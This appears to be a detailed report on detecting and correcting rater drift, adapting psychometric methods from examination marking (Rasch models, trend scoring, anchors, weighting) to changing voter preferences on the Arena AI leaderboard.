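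The simulations covered 78,750 conditions, with 1,000 trials of each. The usual test, which compares average marks, produced far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of answers at each mark, and generally too many with a mixture like NAEP's. It worked well only when the sample matched the original distribution of marks. The corrected tests gave false alarms about 1% to 2% of the time, however the sample was selected. On average, they detected 75% to 79% of the simulated changes. They almost always detected a change in severity as large as one standard deviation of the answers' quality, but seldom detected a change in discrimination alone.

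A comparison of averages can also miss drift, because the average stays the same if raters start giving more top marks and equally more bottom marks. Sgammato and Donoghue (2017), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, recommended a statistic that compares the whole distribution of marks, and it detected such changes well in their simulations. But in the 2025 simulations, it had the same false-alarm problem as the usual test when the sample did not match the original distribution.

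Many programmes also track how often old and new marks agree exactly. NCES expects this to be close to the agreement between raters in the earlier year, which should approach 100% for a simple two-point mathematics question but may be only 60% for a complex writing task marked on six points. On its own, a fall in agreement doesn't show whether raters have become stricter, more lenient or less careful.

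### A separate severity for each period

Rescoring uses only a small sample of answers. A many-facet Rasch model can search for drift in all the marks at once. The simplest version adds one term for the period, such as a day or a year:

log-odds of the higher mark = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − period severity − category threshold

The period term measures how much stricter or more lenient the panel was, on average, in that period. To estimate it, analysts need either some answers that raters marked in more than one period or answers that were randomly assigned to periods. Otherwise, low marks in June could mean that the June raters were strict or that the June candidates were weak.

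A panel average can hide opposite changes in individual raters. If one rater becomes half a logit stricter and another half a logit more lenient, the period term stays at zero, although candidates' marks now depend more on which rater they get. The next version of the model therefore replaces rater severity and period severity with a separate severity for each rater in each period. Specialists call such a change in an individual rater "differential rater functioning over time".

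Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters who treated early and late work differently, raters who moved towards the middle or the ends of the scale, and raters who became more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue. The Rasch methods they tested were useful for finding the first two kinds of change, particularly when it was moderate or large. The methods were much worse at finding practice and fatigue effects, which they detected more than half the time only when the effects were very large. False alarms stayed close to the expected rate throughout.

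Measuring severity doesn't detect all of these changes. Suppose three answers deserve marks of 2, 3 and 4. A rater who gives 3, 3 and 3 has stopped using part of the scale. A rater who gives 4, 2 and 3 uses all of it, but the marks no longer follow the quality of the work. Both raters average 3, as a perfect rater would, so neither looks severe or lenient.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, proposed separate indices for changes in raters' accuracy and in their use of the scale, and explained how to apply them while marking is under way. They tested the indices on marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American students take in secondary school. As the marking progressed, some raters' accuracy changed significantly and others changed how they used the scale, and a check of average severity could have missed both kinds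 of change.

### When each period depends on the one before

Estimating a separate severity for every rater in every period leaves little data for each estimate. Ten raters working for four days need forty severities, each based on a quarter of one rater's marks. If analysts estimate each one independently, a rater who happens to read a few unusual essays on Tuesday may seem to have changed standards since Monday.

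Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, used the fact that most raters change gradually or not at all. For a single essay task, the model has two parts:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (quality − severity of rater r in period t − rater r's threshold for mark k)

severity of rater r in period t ~ Normal(severity of rater r in period t − 1, σ_r)

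The first line is the Rasch formula with personal thresholds and a separate severity for each period. The 1.7 is a conventional scaling factor, so one unit of severity equals 1.7 logits. The second line represents the assumption that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to their severity in the period before. The standard deviation σ_r describes how far that rater's severity tends to move between periods, and it also summarises the rater's drift.

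If a rater's severity was 0.2 on Monday and Tuesday's marks suggest 0.8, the model estimates Tuesday's severity as a value between the two. The estimate is closer to 0.8 when there are more marks from Tuesday or when the rater's severity has varied more on other days.

When every rater marked every essay in Uto's simulations, linking the periods reduced the typical error in the estimates of rater severity from 0.244 to 0.165, on a scale where essay quality had a standard deviation of 1. The link helped more when only two raters marked each essay, reducing the error from 0.401 to 0.277. But it barely improved the estimates of essay quality, whose error fell from 0.569 to 0.552. The method is therefore more useful for finding drifting raters than for correcting candidates' scores. Uto generated the data from the same model, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real marks.

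The test on real marks used essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters each marked all the essays in random order, a quarter on each of four days. Five more raters followed instructions to behave oddly, and three of them had to change their severity from day to day.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, steady (Rater 9) | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
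| Ordinary, changing (Rater 4) | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Told to become stricter (Rater 11) | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Told to become more lenient (Rater 12) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Told to alternate (Rater 13) | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The estimates match the instructions, and Rater 4, who had not been told to change, had a higher σ than Rater 12. Between the second and fourth days, Rater 4's severity rose by 0.58 units, or about one logit, so the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks fell by a factor of about 2.7. Most of the other ordinary raters' severity hardly changed. The strictest and most lenient of the ten were 1.38 units apart on the first day, so lasting differences between raters were larger than any ordinary rater's drift.

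An analyst must also specify in advance how common drift is likely to be. With only two or three raters per essay, assuming almost no drift understated real changes, while allowing for a lot of drift made steady raters look erratic. Uto compared how well several settings fitted the data and recommends one in between. The choice matters less when there are plenty of marks.

### How much trained raters drift

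Changes in severity are common even among trained raters. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews studies that found such changes over three grading periods, over a month of judging dramatic performances and over seven days of marking a large test. In the study of dramatic performances, both experts and novices drifted.

Changes in raters' standards often have a small effect on results. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, followed a test used in several American states through three administrations from 2016 to 2018. They found that mathematics marking was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter with short answers in English. With essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

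*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019) measured rater severity with pre-scored answers, then calculated how much drift changed students' final scores. It reported a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, or under a quarter of one percent of the range. All three researchers work for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company. Effects on separate parts of the test may have been larger, since stricter marking of one trait can offset more lenient marking of another.

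Individual raters are less predictable than such totals suggest. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Neither their severity nor their consistency was stable, so one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly. The group as a whole became more stable when the same raters returned and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them. High turnover also made records of past behaviour much less useful.

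Park's study suggests that drift in severity may be less harmful than drift in discrimination. Park tracked raters month by month in a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, then simulated both kinds of change. Changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into the marking scheme's categories, while changes in discrimination had more. A model can correct for a rater who is consistently stricter, but it can't recover distinctions that the rater no longer makes.

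Testing programmes' methods detect changes in severity much more easily than changes in discrimination. This is a bigger problem for a voting site than for the testing programmes, because a rater's severity does not affect which model wins a decisive vote. The drift that examiners detect best therefore matters least to a ranking based on wins.

### What Arena lacks

Arena has some advantages over an examination board: it has millions of votes, and it assigns models without regard to who is voting, so no group of voters gets an unusually weak set of models. Random allocation similarly made each day's essays comparable in Uto's experiment.

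But Arena assigns only the models at random. Voters write their own prompts, whereas examiners mark answers to questions set by someone else. A voter who often rejects both answers may be strict or may ask hard questions, and if nobody else judges the same prompts, there is no way to tell which from the votes. In Rasch terms, rater severity is confounded with task difficulty. The few prompts that recur across voters help a little, although each voter usually sees different answers to them.

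Arena also has no marking scheme or training, so voters have no agreed standard to drift from. A supervisor would have no basis for telling a voter that a preference for short answers was wrong.

Most voters cast too few votes to monitor individually. The log that Chen and colleagues studied contains 491,867 address codes for about 1.8 million votes, an average of 3.7 each. Even the 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month have an average of only about 15 votes on pairs of frozen models. If someone rejects 17% of pairs and casts half of those 15 votes early and half late, the difference between the two rejection rates has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, compared with an average drift of about 2 points a month.

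Analysts would need roughly 265 votes from one person in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 10-point rise in that person's rejection rate. The most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs, but that is only about 55 to 70 votes each over the whole period, and some of those codes may belong to shared networks. A test with the usual 5% error rate would also raise about 1,200 false alarms among the 24,508 longer-lasting codes if none had changed. An examination board with ten raters would expect about one false alarm for every two times it checked them all.

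Raters in the national English examination became harder to predict when many of them were new. Most Arena voters are new or cast only a few votes, so Arena would probably have trouble detecting changes in their standards even with better records.

### Monitoring groups instead of people

The period and rater-by-period terms can still work if groups of voters take the place of individual raters. For votes that reject both answers, a suitable model would be

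log-odds of rejection = usual level for this pair of models + strictness of group g in month t

The groups could be based on the language of the prompt or the number of earlier votes from the same address code. Chen and colleagues found that, within the same month, votes from address codes with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be rejections. If experienced voters began to cast a larger share of the votes, a statistical model with only one monthly term would show rising strictness, even if neither group had changed.

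Chen and colleagues' regression for returning voters is close to the Rasch model with a period term, but it works in percentage points instead of log-odds and doesn't let voters drift at different rates. A common trend was at least reasonable across models, since rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to test.

Decisive votes need a different term, because a group's severity affects both answers equally. Here analysts would look for changes in how a group sees particular models:

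log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + (shift for A in group g and month t − shift for B in group g and month t)

If the models are frozen and the prompts comparable, a shift points to a change in the raters' taste. Even tracking 20 frozen models across four groups for twelve months would give 960 shifts, about 48 of which would look significant by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap between two evenly matched models, analysts would need about 4,700 decisive votes on that pair from the group in each month, or more votes against shared opponents. Arena has enough votes to do this for a few large groups and well-chosen models, but not for every language and model.

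Uto's link between periods would reduce the noise in both formulas, since a group's strictness in May is probably close to its strictness in April. It suits slow adaptation better than sudden changes. If a new voting page or a burst of publicity changed the votes overnight, the model could make the jump look like a gradual change over several months.

Frozen models are also a weaker reference than old essays. In trend scoring, raters see the same answers again, but a frozen model writes new answers to new prompts. Comparisons among frozen models don't reveal changes in raters' standards that affect all of those models equally. For example, if none of the old models used emoji, voters could start to like or dislike emoji without changing the results between those models.

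Searches found no published study that fitted a many-facet Rasch model to votes from Arena or a similar site. Published uses of the model in AI, such as those by Cong and colleagues and by Sachdeva and Boudol, analyse marks given to single texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* comes closer to monitoring over time, because its essay study tested whether severity changed between versions of the same AI judge. Every judge marked every essay more than once, for a total of over 100,000 scorings. AI judges can do that much marking cheaply, whereas any panel of people would be expensive.

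### Showing saved answers again

Arena could supply the missing shared answers by saving the prompt and both replies from some battles and showing them to different voters each year. This would be trend scoring with pairwise votes, and it would keep the prompts, the models and any hidden settings behind them constant.

Because the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted and a later voter is judging someone else's question, a fair comparison would use votes from bystanders at both dates and ignore the original vote. It would also avoid the selection problem in trend scoring. If Arena chose saved battles because their first voters had rejected both answers, later voters would reject fewer of them even if standards had not changed. Choosing battles at random avoids this, as does collecting several bystander votes on each battle in the first year.

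The number of votes needed is modest for a site of Arena's size. With about 2,600 votes at each date, analysts would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 17% to 20%. Changes in preferences take more votes to detect. If all the saved battles were between the same two evenly matched models, analysts would need about 19,000 decisive votes at each date to detect a 10-point change in the gap between them.

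Some of the saved battles could also serve as pre-scored answers. Jung and colleagues found that when only one answer to a mathematics question was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. Repeating a fixed set of such questions would show whether voters were becoming less accurate, and about 2,000 votes at each date would usually be enough to detect a fall to 70%. This method would work only for questions with a right answer, and most questions people ask Arena's models don't have one.

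To find out whether the same people had changed, Arena would have to show saved battles again to voters who had judged them before. Accounts would make this easier than address codes do, and a gap of several months would make voters less likely to remember their first choice. The sample would need to be large, because 80 repeats were too few to show whether one of the two annotators of research papers had nearly doubled their use of a label. If thousands of returning voters each judged a few repeats, Arena could measure their average drift, but it could not reliably estimate the drift of any one voter.

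## Correcting for drift, and deciding what to correct towards

Saved answers can reveal drift because they stay the same while the voters change. Ordinary votes have no such fixed point. Suppose model A beats model B 57% of the time in January and 50% in June, so that its lead of about 50 rating points disappears. One of the models may have changed, voters may have tired of A's style, or they may have started asking questions that suit B. The June result depends on the sum of these effects:

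A's lead in June = A's lead in January + change in the models + change in the voters + change in the questions

The votes show only that the three changes add up to −50 points. The changes could be −50, 0 and 0, or 0, −20 and −30, and more votes would only measure the total more precisely. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations predict the same data. Every correction for drift gets around the problem by assuming that something stayed constant. Arena's style adjustment, for example, assumes that how much voters value length doesn't change over time.

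### Anchors can drift too

An examination that hires new raters each year can link them to the old scale through raters who worked in both years, but only if those shared raters kept the same standards. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, imagines ten raters, of whom four, A to D, also marked the previous examination. In the second year, A and C are more lenient relative to B and D than they were in the first. Either A and C have become more lenient or B and D have become stricter, and the marks fit both explanations equally well. The choice between these explanations matters for every candidate, because the severities of the six new raters are measured against these four.

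O'Neill suggests looking at the raters' records. Those whose severity held steady in earlier examinations probably held steady this time, and the analyst can treat the others as new raters. He also recommends using enough anchors that one or two unstable ones stand out. This makes a wrong choice less likely but can't rule it out.

Test makers also link years by reusing questions, but a question that people mark can seem harder just because its raters have become stricter. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, studied samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 students from consecutive years of a statewide test. They adjusted for differences between the two years' raters using a rescoring of the first year's test. For writing, the adjustment significantly changed the estimated properties of the test and moved some students to a different proficiency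 level. The raters were not consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects, so a single correction for the whole year would not have worked.

On Arena, a frozen model can serve as the anchor, as Mixtral did in LMArena's charts. Several anchors are better than one because analysts can check them against each other. Suppose five frozen models have kept the same rating gaps for a year, and then one falls 30 points relative to the other four. Voters could have changed their opinion of that one model. But if the other four are models from 2023 that write plainly and the fifth uses headings and emoji, voters may instead have come to like plain answers more, which would raise all four ratings together. Anchors should therefore differ in style as well as in strength.

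In November 2026, Arena started anchoring its scores for AI agents to a set of established models. According to its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a model's score now "doesn't drop just because the field average changes". This keeps the arrival of stronger models from lowering the scores of the others, but it does not correct for changes in how users respond to the established models.

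An anchor also has to remain available and unchanged. Arena's policy allows it to retire a model once a newer version exists, which covers most old models. Models with public weights can be brought back, but the same weights may perform differently on another company's servers. Arena lists versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately for this reason.

Some comparisons depend on a single anchor. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) puts three releases of Arena votes and one from the French site Compar:IA on a common scale using the only model that appears in all four. If Compar:IA's users like that model 30 points more than Arena's voters do, every other model on the French site will score 30 points too low.

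### The re-anchoring test on frozen models

Chen and colleagues tested whether frozen models could be used to correct for the rise in "both are bad" votes. For each frozen model, they set aside all its votes and used the remaining pairs of frozen models to estimate how much the rejection rate had changed in each month. They then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

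Eighteen models had enough votes for the test, which required at least 10,000 spread over at least four months. The rejection rate on their pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month before the correction and 0.19 points after it. The correction reduced the number of models with a significant rise from seventeen to three, and left one with a significant fall.

The method assumes that the same drift affects all pairs of models, and the small remaining trend suggests this was nearly true. But the subtraction removes any drift the pairs share, including drift caused by harder questions or a redesigned voting page, so the method's success doesn't show that the voters caused it.

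The test also covered only rejections. Only influences that favour some models over others can distort a ranking of decisive votes, so subtracting a monthly change shared by all models would not correct such a ranking.

### Weighting votes to a fixed mix

Analysts can stop a change in the prompt mix from moving the scores by choosing the mix themselves. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define a model's score as its average strength over all prompts. With three kinds of prompt, this is

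score = coding share × strength in coding + writing share × strength in writing + other share × strength in the rest

If the three shares stay at their 2025 values, a later surge in coding prompts affects only how precisely analysts know each strength.

Frauen and colleagues state two conditions for estimating such an average. First, for any given prompt, whether a pair of models received a vote must be independent of what the verdict would have been. Voters who skip a vote because they like neither answer could break this condition. Second, every pair must have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. This fails when a model is retired before a new kind of prompt appears, and weighting cannot correct for it because there are no votes on that model for those prompts.

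Weighting by voters' traits works only for traits that someone recorded. The closest thing to a recorded trait in Arena's public votes is the language of the prompt, and weighting by language alone can make an error larger. In a hypothetical case where each group's preferences stay constant, programmers who write in English choose model A over model B 40% of the time, other English speakers choose it 60% of the time, and everyone else is evenly divided.

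| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers among English-speaking voters | 25% | 75% |
| English speakers' share of all votes | 60% | 40% |
| A's share of English speakers' votes | 55% | 45% |
| A's share of all votes, unweighted | 53% | 48% |
| A's share with English fixed at 60% | 53% | 47% |

Model A goes from 21 rating points ahead to 14 behind in the raw votes, and to 21 behind after weighting. The shift away from English had partly offset the effect of the shift towards programmers, and the weighting removed that offset.

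Weights also reduce precision. In the earlier example, where census weights raised the oldest group from 10% of the votes to 40%, 10,000 weighted votes would be about as informative as 4,900 unweighted ones. Heavy weights make manipulation easier, too. Huang and colleagues cite an attack in which a few hundred false votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top of Arena's ranking. An attacker who pretended to belong to an underrepresented group would need fewer false votes.

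*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a more ambitious scheme, designed for training AI models rather than ranking them. It gives each rater a weight based on their chance of being selected in a lottery for a representative panel, then divides that weight by the number of comparisons they made. On Arena, this division would stop people from gaining influence by voting often. But Arena would need to know each voter's traits and which votes were theirs.

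### Choosing the target population

Weighting requires a target population, the people and questions that a score should represent. The HUMAINE study weighted its votes to the census, so its scores describe the adult public. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, argues that the adult public would have been the wrong target for its own sample. Use of AI rises with education and falls with age, so census weights would have made the sample resemble people who don't use it. The survey instead estimated the make-up of the AI-using population from published rates of AI use and census data. For industry, it multiplied each sector's rate of AI use by that sector's share of employment.

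The choice of target population can matter as much as the correction. In the earlier example, a model gained 40 points among people under 35 and lost 40 among those aged 55 and over, and weighting to the census gave an adjustment of −4. If the target is instead AI users, and 80% of the youngest group, 60% of the middle group and 30% of the oldest use AI, the groups make up 44%, 33% and 22% of the target and the adjustment is +9. The first figure is correct for the census population and the second for AI users.

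The population of AI users also changes as more people start using AI. Weights fixed at the 2026 shares will continue to represent that year's users, but if the weights are updated, the score can change whenever the users do. Arena's default target population is whoever votes, rather than a group that someone chose.

### Using only recent votes

A time window discards votes older than a chosen date. Anyone who uses one assumes that voters and questions changed little within the window. The Elo rule that LMSYS used until December 2023 had a similar but more gradual effect, because each new result reduced the influence of older ones.

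*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows what can happen without a window, using WildTime-arXiv, a benchmark that covers successive years. For each of eleven target years, one method tried to pick the best of 19 models by averaging all earlier results. It always chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although Qwen3-32B-thinking was the best model in ten of those years. Qwen had overtaken Llama, but most of the results in the average came from before the change. This was the most severe failure of this kind in the study. The scores came from a benchmark, not votes, but a pooled ranking of votes could lag in the same way.

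A shorter window leaves fewer votes, which increases the standard error. The table below assumes that a model's lead over an evenly matched rival drifts by 2 points a month and that the pair receives 1,000 decisive votes a month. Votes in a 12-month window are six months old on average, so the estimate lags the current lead by 12 points. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the lag and the standard error.

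| Window | Lag from old votes | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 point | 11 points | 11 points |
| 4 months | 4 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| 12 months | 12 points | 3 points | 12 points |

The best window here is about four months. With ten times as many votes, it would be just under two months. The best length also depends on the rate of drift, which analysts don't know.

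Arena has used a window for at least one model. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, not including the text leaderboard, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. A window for one model makes that model's votes more recent, but older votes on other models still affect the scale. To compare all models at the same date, Arena would have to apply the window to every model, and those without recent votes would disappear from the ranking.

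### AI judges as constant raters

An AI judge doesn't get tired or change its tastes while its version stays the same, so it could in theory serve as a permanent reference, but companies replace their models. The August 2026 audit *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer AI judges on the same 977 Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000. Average marks changed significantly in all five pairs.

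| Change of judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even within one family of models. Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. The audit ran all the judges through one company's servers, so part of each change may have come from the software there. Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study, which came to light when a set of 12 essays sent regularly to every judge came back unmarked.

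Re-marking a fixed set of essays also corrects for drift. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for marking would have seen its students' writing scores fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 essays marked by people reduced the average error to 0.1 points, although a single calibration could still be wrong by up to about 13 points.

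These results concern marks, but a judge's severity cancels out when it compares two answers. The judges' agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases, but the audit's measure of agreement is partly sensitive to severity. The audit is therefore strong evidence against pooling AI judges' marks across versions, but only weak evidence that a new version would rank models differently.

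Lushtaku and colleagues recommend judges with public weights, which nobody can change or withdraw. They point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several well-known benchmarks used as a judge. The best open judge they tested, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.17 for agreement with voters on a sample of English prompts from Arena, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is low, but the researchers themselves scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 prompts in French and English. A frozen judge would not drift, but its biases would stay fixed too, so a model whose style it favoured would keep an undeserved advantage.

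On 30 July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which predicts a new model's score before enough people have voted. Its judge, trained on millions of Arena votes, scores each answer separately and picks the higher-scoring answer in a pair. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains the judge to match recent votes as well as old ones, so the judge can't show whether voters' preferences have changed.

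An old copy of that judge could help detect drift. Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, which suggests that voters' preferences didn't change drastically over the following months. But shifts of several points are possible even with a correlation this high, and the method still used live human votes for all the other models. If Arena kept the April 2026 copy and compared its choices with new votes each year, growing disagreement would be a warning of drift, though it could also come from new kinds of answer that the old judge wasn't trained to assess.

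Another advantage of AI judges is that they can re-score past data. When Arena switched to an AI judge for measuring agents' command-line errors in October 2026, it promised to recalculate scores for earlier dates. It could not ask people who voted in 2023 to vote again with the standards they had then.

### A design that separates the causes

Chen and colleagues propose that voting sites show fixed pairs of answers repeatedly, ask separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, and have the same people return to judge saved answers. Parts of this design have been used elsewhere, but nobody appears to have tried all of it on a public voting site.

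Trend scoring already has raters score old answers again, though with marks instead of pairwise votes. The saved pairs of answers that a voting site shows again should cover different topics, languages and styles, and voters should not know that the answers are old.

Instead of clicking one of the four buttons, a voter would first choose the better answer, then say whether each was good enough. British examiners have already made forced choices between scripts, and Arena collects only decisive votes in its converted chats, though users can skip those. Arena has not tried asking separately whether each answer is acceptable. Separating the two questions would keep strict voters' preferences in the ranking. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, a forced choice would have kept model A's share at 52% instead of letting it fall to 48%.

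Forcing voters to choose adds noise and shrinks the gaps between models, because voters who see no difference will choose more or less at random. A second question may also drive away impatient voters and so change who votes. Arena could measure both effects by showing the new form to a random half of its visitors for a few months before switching completely.

The panel of returning voters is the least tested part. Examinations have long used shared raters to link scores across years, but those raters are selected and trained. O'Neill's advice to prefer stable raters suits an examination with an agreed standard, but a panel chosen that way would represent public taste poorly because it would leave out the people whose taste changes.

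The panel could be fairly small. Suppose its members judge the same saved answers from two evenly matched models twice, and a quarter of their verdicts change by chance. About 9,500 repeated verdicts would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift. The panel could supply these with 475 people judging 20 pairs each, or somewhat more people if each person's verdicts tend to shift together. With different voters at each date, the site would need twice as many verdicts per date.

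Together, the parts would separate causes that are mixed together in ordinary votes.

| Who judges | What they judge | What could change the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The same panel | Saved answers | The panel members themselves |
| Current voters | Saved answers | Changes in individual voters, and a new mix of voters |
| Current voters | Frozen models answering new prompts | The same two causes, plus new questions and hosting |
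| Current voters | Current models | All of these, plus changes in the models |

Subtracting each row from the next gives an estimate of the added cause's effect. If the panel's opinion of a model fell by 5 points and current voters' opinion of the same saved answers fell by 12, the change in the mix of voters would account for about 7. This assumes that the panel changed as much as other long-standing voters did. Panel members who judge old answers every few months may become more critical than people who only use chatbots, so the site should replace some of them each year and compare new members with veterans.

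### Is drift an error?

People who want a fixed standard regard drift as an error in the measuring instrument. This is the view in educational testing, where O'Neill wants all results expressed "from the same frame of reference". A student shouldn't fail because the raters were stricter this year, and an unchanged model shouldn't lose points because voters have become used to something better. If the standard changes, nobody can tell whether a higher score means a better model.

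The opposing view is that a preference score has no meaning apart from what people prefer. Arena describes its rankings as "grounded in community judgment, not static benchmarks", and LMArena has called human preferences subjective, diverse and complex. If people now expect a chatbot to cite its sources, one that doesn't is less useful to them than it was in 2023. A score that kept the old standard would reward models for meeting expectations that people no longer have. There is also no obvious reason to let the first year's voters, a self-selected group of early enthusiasts, permanently set the standard for everyone who came later.

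Each view has weaknesses. A fixed standard becomes less relevant as people find new uses for AI, and saved answers from 2023 are little help in judging how well a model manages a week of programming. Current votes may change for reasons unrelated to people's needs, such as a fashion for emoji. Current users may also disagree with one another, and Haghtalab and colleagues warn that a single score can systematically misrepresent users who want different behaviour from a model, whatever the date of the votes.

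The two sides disagree about fewer kinds of drift than it may seem.

| Change | For a fixed standard | For current wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters become stricter | Remove | Keep |
| Voters' taste in style changes | Remove | Keep |
| The mix of voters changes | Remove | Keep only if the target population changed in the same way |
| The prompt mix changes | Remove | Keep only if people's real use of AI changed in the same way |
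| Voters read less carefully | Remove | Remove |

Arena's text ranking pools votes from all dates, so it neither holds the voters' standard fixed nor records only current wishes, and it does not fully satisfy either side. Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms publish both a fixed-standard measure and a current one, so readers could choose the one they need. This would take little extra work once a site had a set of saved answers.

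### What a buyer, a developer and a historian need

A company choosing a chatbot for its staff needs to know what people prefer now, so it should look at recent votes on the kinds of task its staff do, weighted towards people like them. The acceptability question would also help, because the better of two models may still be too poor to use. If employees complain after the contract is signed that the model has got worse, the company can't tell from the complaints alone whether the model or the employees changed. It should have them compare new answers with saved ones from the start of the contract, without telling them which are which.

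A developer comparing a new version of a model with an old one can avoid most corrections by testing both at the same time with the same raters. Drift becomes a problem when the developer reuses old data. An answer that a rater labelled acceptable in 2023 might not have passed in 2024, so a training set that pools labels from both years mixes two standards. If the product should satisfy today's users, the developer should favour recent labels. If the target is fixed, such as a minimum level of accuracy, the developer should have raters re-mark some of the old answers and adjust the labels accordingly.

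Measuring progress over time requires a fixed standard. On Arena, voters chose "both are bad" about as often in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023, but over those fifteen months the rejection rate for the same frozen pairs rose by 17.8 percentage points. If that rise came entirely from the voters and applied equally to all models, voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected only about 3% of the August 2024 battles. The margin of error extends to about 8%, and harder questions may explain part of the rise. Even so, the models had improved greatly by the first voters' standards, although they left people in August 2024 about as dissatisfied as before.
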